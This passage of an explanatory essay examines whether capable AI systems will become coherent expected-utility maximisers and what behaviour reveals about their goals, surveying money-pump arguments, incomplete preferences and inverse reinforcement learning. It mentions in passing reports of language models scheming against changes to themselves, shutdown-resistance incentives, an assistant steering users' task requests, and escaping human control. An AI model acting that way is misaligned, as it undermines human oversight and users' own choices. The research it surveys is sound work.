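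If the first die shows anything but a 9, you win nothing under either setting, so you have wasted your penny. If it shows a 9, setting A now gives you $1 million for certain and B gives you a 90% chance of $5 million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. Either way, you would have won the same prize and kept your money by leaving the switch alone.

A little foresight prevents this loss, because someone who expects to move the switch back has no reason to pay the first penny. Philosophers have therefore designed money pumps for agents that know every offer in advance. In the most thorough treatment, a 2022 book, Johan Gustafsson uses these pumps to argue that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms.

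### From a norm to a forecast

The argument about AI uses the same pumps to reach a different conclusion:

1. An agent that violates any of the axioms is open to dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable AI systems will satisfy the axioms.
4. An agent that satisfies the axioms has an expected-utility representation.
5. So we can represent sufficiently capable AI systems as expected-utility maximisers.

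Step 4 is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Step 2 is the bridge premise. At the start of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky asks why an AI would care about a formalism just because academics like it. Step 2 is meant as an answer, since it requires the system to care only about losing things it values, not about the axioms.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), which claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that arises from von Neumann's work on economics. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, gives the reasoning. Markets and evolution both make agents more rational, because business rivals and competing species exploit each other's irrationalities. But this pressure acts only on weaknesses that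 a competitor is currently exploiting. A self-improving AI would look for every possible vulnerability in its own structure and remove them all if this didn't take too many resources. On this account, the AI would make itself rational and depend less on outside pressure to do so.

Omohundro applied this argument to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. But his talk defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. A system that fits this definition is already close to being a utility maximiser, and the argument was supposed to establish, among other things, that learned systems fit it.

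Yudkowsky's 2015 article makes a more careful claim, granting that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real system. Suppose we ask an advanced agent how probable a mathematical statement is, and it answers 40%. We then ask how probable it is that the statement and a helpful lemma are both true. The lemma shows the agent how a proof might go, so it answers 60%. Two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone, so anyone comparing the answers will see that they are incoherent.

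Yudkowsky argues instead that a superior agent will look coherent to humans, because we won't be able to predict any large violation in advance. If we could foresee one, the agent could too, and it would find the violation worth removing if the damage were large enough to matter.

This is a claim about our knowledge as much as about the agent. A weak chess player can't predict which mistake a grandmaster will make, but can be quite sure that grandmasters make mistakes. If we can't name an agent's errors, that is a reason not to base a forecast on any particular error, but a weaker reason to forecast that there won't be any. Arbital acknowledges that this final step could fail, but reports no known case where it does. It also lists some ways around the argument. Harmless violations might survive, and developers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of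 computing power while preventing it from modifying itself. The article warns against relying on coherence in a safety plan that has no fallback.

### Three ways a system could become coherent

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, points out that coherence arguments won't "fly in from the platonic realm and reshape irrational creatures", so some process has to make agents coherent. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) suggests that the agent might reform itself, that the process producing it might favour coherence, or that coherent agents might win in competition. It helps to separate explanations based on deliberate design from those based on selection, because they need different evidence.

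The argument that agents will correct themselves assumes that capable systems will find their harmful inconsistencies and be willing and able to remove them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) breaks this assumption into four conditions. An agent with circular preferences would have to notice the circle, expect to lose enough to make the problem a priority, treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its preferences. Noticing the circle is difficult for a system whose preferences aren't written down anywhere.

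To support this premise, we would want to see a system lose something through inconsistent choices and then, without anyone pointing out the problem, choose more consistently both in that situation and in new ones. It wouldn't be enough for the system to agree that cyclic preferences are bad.

The selection argument doesn't require any insight from the system. It assumes that training or competition penalises violations of the axioms heavily, and across a wide enough range of choices. Training can only penalise violations that occur during training, so the coherence it produces may not extend to unfamiliar situations. To support the argument, we would need measurements showing that coherence rises during training even for choices that training never rewarded. We would also need evidence that incoherence made the discarded systems worse, because the others might have survived for unrelated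 reasons.

The argument from design assumes that developers want coherent systems and know how to make them. Developers can't write a utility function into a learned system, so they would have to instil coherence through training and then test for it. They also want systems that act as they would wish, which is not quite the same as wanting coherent ones. In one of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be perfectly coherent, with fixed preferences that depend on the day of the week, but you would still want to change it to agree with you. Evidence that developers aim for obedient or useful systems therefore isn't evidence that they aim for coherent ones.

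### Whether a theorem supports the argument

Critics have also disputed step 1. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows that agents without an expected-utility representation are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the axioms to a formula, and neither it nor Savage's theorem is about losses. "Dutch book" results are about guaranteed losses from bets, but they only restrict an agent's degrees of belief. An agent that meets those restrictions can still have circular preferences and pay for taxi rides that bring it back to where it started.

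The closest candidate is the complete class theorem, which states that a policy for responding to observations avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable assignment of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The remaining arguments are money pumps, which aren't theorems, because each one relies on assumptions about how the agent will respond to the offers.

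A defender can get a theorem by narrowing the setting. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) proves one for a world where the current state and action fully determine the next state, and for values that concern only the state at some final time. A forecaster doesn't need a theorem if the assumptions behind the money pumps are likely to hold for real systems. Thornley mainly disputes one of these assumptions, which is used in the pump for completeness. If it fails, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms are weakened too, because they assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

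### How incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation

In *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, Mandler (2025) explains that preferences can be incomplete when someone thinks several utility functions are reasonable and those functions rank the options differently. This is called a *preferential gap*. Unlike indifference, a gap can remain after one option is slightly improved. For example, if you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to one of them probably won't settle the choice.

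The pump for completeness exploits this:

1. The agent has the egg and a dollar, and someone offers it the album in exchange. It has no preference either way, so it may accept.
2. It now has the album, and someone offers it the egg without the dollar. Again it has no preference, so it may accept.
3. It ends up with the egg alone, when it could have kept the egg and the dollar.

The weakness in this argument is that the agent's preferences permit both swaps but require neither. Thornley suggests a rule that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. By accepting the album, the agent turned down the egg and the dollar. It likes the egg alone less than the egg and the dollar, so the rule forbids the second swap and the agent keeps the album. The agent hasn't gone against its preferences, since it never preferred the egg to the album, and it hasn't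 ended up with anything worse than what it had at the start.

The rule never forces an agent to go against its preferences if the agent knows what offers are coming, can plan ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose such an agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B only if B is worse than A, and obeying it would hurt the agent only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Since both options would be worse than A, the agent would have foreseen this and taken A in the first place.

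The rule doesn't help the taxi passenger, whose strict preferences form a cycle. It would stop him taking the second taxi, because he has already turned down Berkeley with $1,000, which he prefers to San Jose with $900. He would be stuck in San Francisco with $950, though he would rather be in San Jose with $900. So the rule protects agents that can't compare some options, but it doesn't answer the argument against cyclic preferences.

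The usual objection to Thornley's rule is that it makes an agent's choice depend on the past, when a rational agent's choice should depend only on what can still happen. Gustafsson's pump relies on a principle of this kind. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that Thornley's rule, and a more formal one by the philosopher Sami Petersen, give strong reason to doubt this principle. The principle is even weaker as a forecast, because real systems might not ignore what they had turned down, even if ideal agents would. A language model receives the earlier part of a conversation as input to each new answer, so its design doesn't prevent it from taking its past choices into account.

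### Whether agents would fill in the gaps

*Why Not Subagents?* replies by treating an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members would gain from a contract that completes the committee's preferences. Suppose John ranks pizzas in the order pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, while David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. They switch from one pizza to another only if both agree. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

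Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two situations they face. On heads they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on tails they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John would veto the swap on heads and David would veto the one on tails, which leaves an even chance of mushroom or anchovy. If they agree beforehand to make both swaps, they have an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni instead. They both prefer this, because anchovy is as likely as before and pepperoni has replaced mushroom. From then on they act as if they had a complete ranking, with pepperoni over anchovy and anchovy over mushroom.

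This gives some agents a reason to act as if their preferences were complete. But the contract depends on the odds of different swaps coming up. If only the swap from anchovy to pepperoni could come up, David would gain nothing by agreeing to it. An agent could therefore plan sensibly for each situation without ever adopting one ranking for all of them. A forecaster who watched it in one situation would see what looked like complete preferences, and might make wrong predictions by assuming they applied elsewhere.

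### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

The philosopher Adam Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how a system behaves. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), he instead finds the gap in step 1 at continuity. An agent might prefer paying a penny to accepting any risk of some disaster, however small. It would pay the same penny to avoid a 10% risk or a 0.01% risk. That may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the penny always buys something the agent wants.

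Bales also rejects step 2. Incoherence harms an agent only if the agent meets a sequence of choices that leaves it worse off. To set up such a sequence, someone would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the goods to trade. An agent can also meet one by accident, but ordinary experience would only teach it to avoid the sequences that come up. And someone who wants to take advantage of an AI has other methods that work on coherent agents too, such as lying to it or using better knowledge of the stock market.

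Becoming more coherent can make an agent worse at achieving its goals. The effort it spends removing inconsistencies could have gone into understanding the stock market, for example. Computing the best choice is also intractable for many utility functions when the agent describes the world in detail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably make choices that both satisfy the axioms and maximise the function. An agent with such a function can either approximate the best choices or satisfy the axioms by giving up on doing even roughly well by its original goals.

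Successful organisations suggest that the costs can outweigh the benefits. Suppose a company's board has three members:

| Member | Ranking of the plans |
|---|---|
| Alice | Z, then X, then Y |
| Bob | X, then Y, then Z |
| Carol | Y, then Z, then X |

A company board that votes by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards still vote this way, presumably because nobody exploits these cycles to take their money or because voting has advantages that make up for the losses. Bales adds that researchers have found that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because simpler preferences are easier to keep consistent. Bales says that neither comparison settles much about AI. Still, both give some reason not to assume that pressure to be competent removes every violation of the axioms.

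Bales is left with a weaker version of step 2, in which pressure to perform well will push AI systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers mainly in situations they often meet, and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. This premise is more useful to forecasters because it indicates where to expect coherence. It also undermines forecasts about unprecedented situations, such as a system's first chance to escape human control, because the system won't have met them before.

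Even the full conclusion, that capable AI systems will satisfy the axioms, would not be very informative on its own because every behaviour fits some utility function, as the AI researcher Rohin Shah has stressed. Bales concludes that forecasters also need substantive claims about which utility functions AI systems are likely to have. Their forecasts might then depend more on those claims than on the axioms.

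### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace disagrees with Shah and defends a modest form of the argument. A utility function that fits a system's behaviour doesn't make the system coherent, since coherence also depends on what happens inside it. Grace's example is an assistant that arranges a gym membership for you. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount that limits you to evenings. You now pay $6 a week for less than you had at $5. An observer could say that the assistant likes that sequence of deals, but if it really wants you to have a good membership and keep your money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, its own aims give it a reason to change.

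Grace also expects such changes to have a typical direction. Suppose a creature will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. It is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to start wanting something unrelated, such as riding dolphins. It will then want much the same things as before but waste less effort working against itself, so it will pursue them more effectively. Grace therefore thinks that pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

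The strength of this pressure is unknown. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. This is only loose evidence about AI, because computers have quickly acquired other abilities that took humans just as long, and because the effect of the pressure depends on how easily a system can change itself. AI Impacts allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Knowing only its direction, a forecaster can raise the probability of coherent systems but can't say by how much.

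### Whether an incoherent agent has reason to change

Most of these arguments assume that an agent that discovers a money pump in its own preferences will want to get rid of it. AI Impacts points out that the agent could instead decide that its preferences are fine. The taxi passenger knows that he lost $150, but also that he made three journeys, each of which he thought was worth more than its price. He could decide that his preferences are faulty, or that spending $150 to end up where he started was a good use of money.

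Arbital avoids the problem by assuming that the man's preferences about money are coherent even though his preferences about cities are not, so his loss can be measured in money. This is a reasonable assumption about many agents, but the argument then depends on how coherent the agent already is. If the incoherence extends to everything the agent values, there may be no fixed standard for saying that it has lost anything.

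The argument is even harder to make for an agent that builds its successor. Bales imagines an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is deciding how to train the system that will replace it. To make the successor's preferences transitive, the AI cannot copy all of its own. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A, and its maker, which prefers C, will regard this as paying to make things worse. An incoherent agent can have reasons both for and against making preferences coherent, and money pumps supply only the reasons in favour. This matters for forecasts in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones.

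### AI tools with local preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject expected utility as a description of people and as a norm for people and machines. Their descriptive complaint includes a softened version of the theory that AI researchers often use to infer what people want from what they choose. In this model, the probability of choosing option c is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of c).

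When β is zero, people choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably. The model allows for mistakes, but for any positive β people still choose the better of two options more often than the worse one, and the probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities. The model therefore can't explain why rewording Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem changed people's answers.

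Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that rationality doesn't require completeness. An agent can be rational with gaps in its preferences, as long as someone could fill them without creating a contradiction. Developers can then choose whether to leave such gaps, and may have good reasons to do so. People can't always rank their own values, and an AI with a complete ranking would steer them towards outcomes they hadn't decided to prefer. Complete rankings can also give capable systems dangerous incentives, such as a reason to resist shutdown.

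They propose a *locally coherent* tool instead. Within one task, such as planning a journey, people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other, so a utility function may suit the task well. But a general assistant that adds up its rewards across many tasks can gain by influencing which tasks you give it. If it earns ten points for a good summary and four for a good proof, it gains six points by persuading you to ask for a summary instead of a proof.

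To remove this incentive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant a complete ranking only among sequences of events in which the user asks for the same tasks at the same times. For example, the assistant would rank all the ways of handling a morning in which the user asks for a summary at nine and a proof at ten. It would have no preference between that morning and one in which the user asks for two summaries, so it would not reliably push the user towards either. The proposal builds on Thornley's work on systems that don't resist being shut down.

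Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that it isn't clear how to train incomplete preferences into large systems. If the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* is right, the gaps also might not last, because an assistant that could plan across tasks might gain by filling them in. Anyone who wants to build these tools therefore needs to know whether incomplete preferences are stable. These engineers would treat completeness, which philosophers debate as a norm, as a fault to guard against.

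### Other forms a mature mind could take

*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* is a forum post from around the end of 2024 about whether the utility maximiser is one stable form among several. ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern.) The post starts from reports of language models scheming to prevent changes to themselves, and suggests three possible explanations. Perhaps any mind would do this once clever enough. Perhaps the models are imitating what people have written about AI, in which case different predictions might have produced different behaviour. Or they may be developing into something else that resembles a utility maximiser only in some situations.

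The ideal could also become an accurate description through imitation. A model could come to act like a utility maximiser because its training texts describe advanced AI that way. Researchers could test this by training similar models with and without such texts and comparing their behaviour. If both kinds acted alike, imitation would be a poor explanation.

The post offers an economy as a possible different stable form, because it becomes more powerful over time without having a fixed utility function. It lacks one because preparing for one event changes who has influence in others. Suppose Ana has $100 and wants the town to build a park, Ben has $90 and wants a market, and the richer of the two gets their way. The town builds a park. If there is also a chance of flooding, which worries only Ana, she spends $20 on flood defences. If the flood doesn't come, she has $80, so Ben is richer and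 the town builds a market. The chance of a flood has changed what the town builds when there is no flood, which independence forbids.

The post calls economies only a possible example because its author doesn't know of a mathematical account of how an economy would protect itself from invaders or thieves. The author also doesn't know of a mathematical account of how a utility maximiser would stop parts of its own mind from acquiring new goals.

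In the comments, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that many desires that aren't about the future are also stable. Someone who cares about being honest, for example, won't usually plan to stop caring about it. But Byrnes also thinks that, other things being equal, agents that care only about the distant future will have more effect on it than other agents will.

The reply is that such agents may have reason to create minds unlike their own. An AI whose only goal was to map one branch of mathematics might need results from many others. Supervising researchers takes a lot of effort, so the AI might do better to create researchers that love mathematics for its own sake and let them work unsupervised. These researchers would then do much of the work without sharing their maker's goal.

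## What behaviour alone can reveal about an agent's goal

Even if a capable AI system maximises some utility function, a forecaster would still have to find out which one. A learned system has no written function to consult, so the main evidence is usually its behaviour. How much the forecaster can infer from it depends on what else they can assume.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a simple recipe for a utility function that fits any agent at all. List what the agent would do after every possible history, meaning everything that has happened so far. Then define

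U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 if it would not.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and anything that ever acts differently scores less, so the agent maximises U. The same construction works for a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A".

These functions can't predict anything, because we have to know what the agent will do before we can write one down. Suppose we have watched the robot twitch left or right a hundred times and want to predict its next ten twitches. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and for each one there is a utility function that fits both the first hundred twitches and that sequence. Knowing that the robot maximises some utility function therefore doesn't rule out any of them.

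Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't help, because most of its axioms are about lotteries. Someone who watches a robot with fixed habits sees no lotteries, only one history happening instead of others. They can only check that the robot's ranking of histories is transitive, and they can always make up a transitive ranking with the actual history at the top.

Shah uses the recipe to argue that an intelligent system need not have goals. The twitching robot might contain an excellent model of the world that never affects its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about the people who build AI and doesn't follow from any theorem about rational choice.

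### Assumptions that give the claim content

Forecasters can make the claim informative by limiting which utility functions they consider. One way is to allow only utilities over outcomes, such as the state of the world at a given time. If the taxi passenger's utility depends only on which city he is in and how much money he has, and he likes money, no function fits a round trip that costs him $150. If it can depend on the whole journey, he may simply have wanted a tour. Utilities over outcomes also support predictions: a traveller who only wants to be at the airport by noon will take another road if the usual one is closed. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system has utilities of this kind, and adds that they leave out things we care about. (The same bank balance might come from work or from theft.)

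An observer can also learn more from behaviour by expecting goals to have short descriptions. Many of the functions that fit the robot's first hundred twitches specify an arbitrary list of later movements, so this observer would give them little weight. Shah thinks a utility function explicitly written into a system would have to be fairly simple, and that maximising it would usually lead to behaviour we would call goal-directed. A learned system has no such written function, so we would need some other reason to expect its goal to be simple.

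Evidence about an agent's beliefs is also useful, if it comes from somewhere other than the agent's choices. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) points out that we can infer what an agent wants from its choices only if we know what it believes, and vice versa. A man who goes out without an umbrella may expect sunshine, or he may not mind getting wet. If we learn that he has just read a forecast of heavy rain, the second explanation becomes more likely.

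### What being a maximiser would mean for a real system

Grace replied to Shah that coherence also depends on what happens inside a system. In Grace's example, there are two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically, but Grace expects the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

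The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that Grace hasn't said which internal features count as preferences. Grace tentatively suggested that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. Ngo replies that this again defines preferences by behaviour, so the definition is open to Shah's criticism. He thinks the debate mainly lacks an explanation of what it would mean for a real system to be a coherent maximiser. A stronger argument that AI will become one wouldn't provide that explanation.

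Ngo compares utility to the health points in a video game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about these points, such as that more is always better. People also die if they suffer enough damage, and a doctor deciding whom to treat first might find such a score useful. But an engineer trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work.

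Grace's definition isn't quite as empty as Shah's recipe, because it depends on whether a system favours the same outcomes in different circumstances, and the twitching robot doesn't seem to. But somebody has to specify the outcomes and the circumstances. We can do this for the couples in the cars because we know a lot about people and their holidays. Researchers know much less about which parts of a neural network would correspond to the two passengers.

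### Inferring goals from actions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to infer an agent's goals from its actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The system then learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns a lot of reward. In the inverse problem, researchers start with the policy and try to infer the reward function. To do this, they need a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how an agent's policy depends on its reward function. For example, they might assume that the agent always takes the best action, or that it takes better actions more often.

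Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse two problems with this approach. The first is underdetermination, meaning that several rewards usually fit the same policy even with a fixed behavioural model. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, but some matters a lot. If a delivery robot always waits in a lobby that has both a charger and a lift, we can't tell which of them attracts it until someone moves the charger. Watching an agent in several environments can therefore narrow down its goal, but a forecaster often wants to know what it will do in an environment where nobody has watched it.

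The other problem is that the behavioural model is always somewhat wrong. Most work in the field assumes that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that people give extra weight to what they can have immediately. Someone might plan every evening to go to the gym the next morning, then stay in bed. We may infer that they don't care about exercise if our model leaves out this bias. Skalse and Abate study whether a small error in the behavioural model leads to a small or large error in the inferred reward, and derive exact conditions under which the standard models still give the right answer. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models led to large errors that shrank as the models improved.

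How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. An engineer who only wants a machine to copy a person's driving can use a reward that doesn't match the driver's own goals. But a forecaster needs the reward to be right, because the forecast applies it to new situations.

### When the agent's competence is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has no behavioural model and must infer the agent's reward together with its decision procedure, which they call a *planner*. The planner p turns a reward R into a policy π, so p(R) = π. The observer knows the whole policy, and therefore what the agent would do in every situation in its environment.

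Even so, every reward is possible, because for any reward there is a planner that turns it into that policy. Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing (every reward is zero) | It follows π whatever the reward |
| To do exactly what π prescribes | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing what π prescribes | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

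The middle row resembles Shah's recipe. The last row is an example of a more general trick. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. So an agent that wants something and pursues it well acts exactly like an agent that wants the opposite and pursues it badly. If a chess player wins most games, watching more games won't tell us whether the player wants to win and chooses good moves or wants to lose and chooses terrible ones.

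A player who usually wins a game may be trying to win, or may be trying to lose and doing it badly. With more skill, the first player would win even more often and the second would start to lose. Forecasts about more capable successors of today's AI systems face the same difficulty, because they assume that the goal stays fixed while the planner gets better.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler explanation isn't enough to identify an agent's goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. For any pair that fits the policy, we can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than these three. Adding two minus signs also takes very little code, so the chess player who wants to lose is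 about as simple as the one who wants to win.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would find reasonable is longer than the trivial ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include details like this. The results about the trivial and reversed pairs are firmer, though they assume a programming language in which the operations needed to build these pairs are short.

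So a preference for simple goals helps a forecaster who already knows that a system pursues its goal competently, but it doesn't help much if the system's competence is also uncertain.

People constantly judge what others want and where they went wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that nobody can derive these from observation alone. But people disagreed when Slovic and Tversky asked them in 1974 for the rational answer to Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Observers who disagree about the rational answer may also disagree about what someone who picks A and D wants. Assumptions that work for people could also mislead us about a neural network, which doesn't share our biology or upbringing.

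### A maximiser whose goal we know

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes much more favourable assumptions. The agent acts as if it has a model of what causes what, and takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer knows what the utility is and can measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer also has data on the results of every possible decision in one environment. The agent is *grounded* in that environment, which means that its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of each decision there.

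Suppose someone changes the environment by fixing a variable Z at the value z. Bellot and colleagues call the agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision in the new environment, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability. Let c be what the agent sees before it decides. Let P₁ and E₁ be the probabilities and averages in the original environment when the agent takes decision 1, and let P₀ and E₀ be the same for decision 0. The observer can rule out decision 0 in favour of decision 1 if

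E₁(Y | c, z) P₁(c, z) / (P₁(c, z) + 1 − P₁(z))

is greater than

(E₀(Y | c, z) P₀(c, z) + 1 − P₀(z)) / (P₀(c, z) + 1 − P₀(z)).

The first expression is the lowest utility the agent could expect from decision 1 after the change. The second is the highest it could expect from decision 0. If no pair of decisions meets this condition, two models fit all the data but lead the agent to choose differently, so the observer can't rule out anything.

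The formula is simpler when the agent sees nothing before it decides and Y is either 0 or 1. Both denominators then equal 1, and the condition becomes

P₁(Y = 1, z) > P₀(Y = 1, z) + 1 − P₀(z).

The term 1 − P₀(z) is the share of cases in which Z originally had a value other than z. Nobody has seen how these cases turn out when Z is fixed at z. We count them all as failures to get the lowest value for decision 1, and all as successes to get the highest value for decision 0.

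### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that chooses between two treatments. Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Z describes the patient's blood pressure and is also 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and the AI can't tell them apart:

| Patient type | Blood pressure (Z) | Result of treatment 0 | Result of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
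| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 1 works for three types and treatment 0 for two, so the AI prefers treatment 1. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who all take another drug, which fixes Z at 1. Which treatment will the AI choose for them?

Types 1 and 4 already had Z = 1, so the drug doesn't change their results. Treatment 1 works for both types, who make up 40% of patients, and treatment 0 works only for type 4, who make up 20%. The other three types make up 60% of patients, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment when Z is 1. The AI may therefore expect treatment 1 to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20% to 80%.

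The worst case for treatment 1 compared with treatment 0 is

0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4,

and the worst case for treatment 0 compared with treatment 1 is

0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

The observer can rule out a treatment only if one of these numbers is above zero. Neither is, so the AI could choose either treatment. In one model that fits the table, treatment 1 will work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In another, treatment 1 will work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. So even though the AI maximises expected utility and the observer knows its goal and has perfect data, the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

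More relevant data would help. Suppose 90% of the original patients had Z = 1. Suppose also that the patients who had Z = 1 and did well made up 80% of all patients under treatment 1, but only 20% under treatment 0. Then treatment 1 would work for at least 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for at most 20% + 10% = 30%, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. Data from several environments, or knowledge of which variables affect which, can also narrow the range.

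Weaker assumptions make the AI harder to predict. If its beliefs about the original patients may be slightly wrong, the two bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. Training might also have given the AI a goal that only resembles the intended one. Suppose a patient who does well by the intended measure has at least a 90% chance of also doing well by the AI's own measure. The bounds are then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. Both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, if we know nothing about how the two measures are related, or if the AI knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what.

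Some of an agent's beliefs stay hidden however much data we collect on its behaviour. For example, Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing that a patient would have done equally well had they belonged to a different social group. An observer could therefore never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI intends to be unfair, in the sense of expecting a patient's group to affect how well they do.

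These bounds describe what is possible without measuring how likely it is. A doctor who finds the second model of the drug's effects absurd might confidently expect the AI to choose treatment 1. The doctor would be assuming that the AI's model resembles their own, which the AI's choices so far don't establish.

### Rationality as a condition for having goals

In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak adds an *interpretive use* of expected utility to the normative and descriptive ones. An interpreter assumes that an agent is roughly rational and uses this to work out what it believes and wants. The philosopher Frank Ramsey measured beliefs this way in 1926. Suppose a woman wants a prize and doesn't otherwise care how a coin lands. If she would rather win it on heads than on tails, she must think heads is more likely. The inference works only if she chooses sensibly given her beliefs.

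In the 1970s Donald Davidson applied the idea to a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings all at once. David Lewis stated one of the rules as the principle that rational agents maximise expected utility given what they believe and want, and he thought this was close to true by definition. On this view, it makes no sense to attribute goals to something whose behaviour has nothing to do with achieving them.

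People violate expected utility theory and still understand each other. Buchak's explanation is that we interpret a person's preferences as a whole. Suppose a woman usually takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50%, but one day leaves it at home although she is almost certain it will rain. We would find the coherent set of preferences closest to her actual ones, infer her beliefs and desires from it, and treat the exception as carelessness rather than as evidence that she likes getting wet. If no coherent set were close, we couldn't make sense of her behaviour as intentional action.

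This makes Kreps's two uses harder to separate. To describe what an agent wants, the interpreter needs a standard of rational choice, and if philosophers changed their minds about the right standard, the interpreter might attribute different goals. A normative theorist, in turn, sometimes needs a description of what the agent wants. Suppose a man will pay $200 extra for a new car with a radio, but wouldn't pay $200 to add a radio to a car without one. The theorist can say that these choices conflict, but can't say which one is the mistake without finding out how much he really wants a radio.

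Interpreters also have to decide how the agent sees its options. As with Sen's guest and the apples, a finer description of the outcomes can remove an apparent conflict between choices. If interpreters could always draw such distinctions, no choices would conflict, and interpretation would be as uninformative as Shah's recipe. Buchak compares several rules for limiting these distinctions. The philosopher John Broome would allow a distinction between two outcomes only if it is rational to care about it, which builds a norm of rationality into the description. Others would allow it only if the agent does care about it, which requires evidence of the agent's psychology beyond its choices.

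From the interpretive use, a forecaster can conclude only that a system with goals must pursue them more or less sensibly, though it may still often break the axioms. A forecaster who assumes rough rationality to identify a system's goals can't then use those goals as evidence that the system is rational. Buchak adds that the method fails if an agent has no stable beliefs and desires independent of how its choices are presented.

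### Interpreting language models

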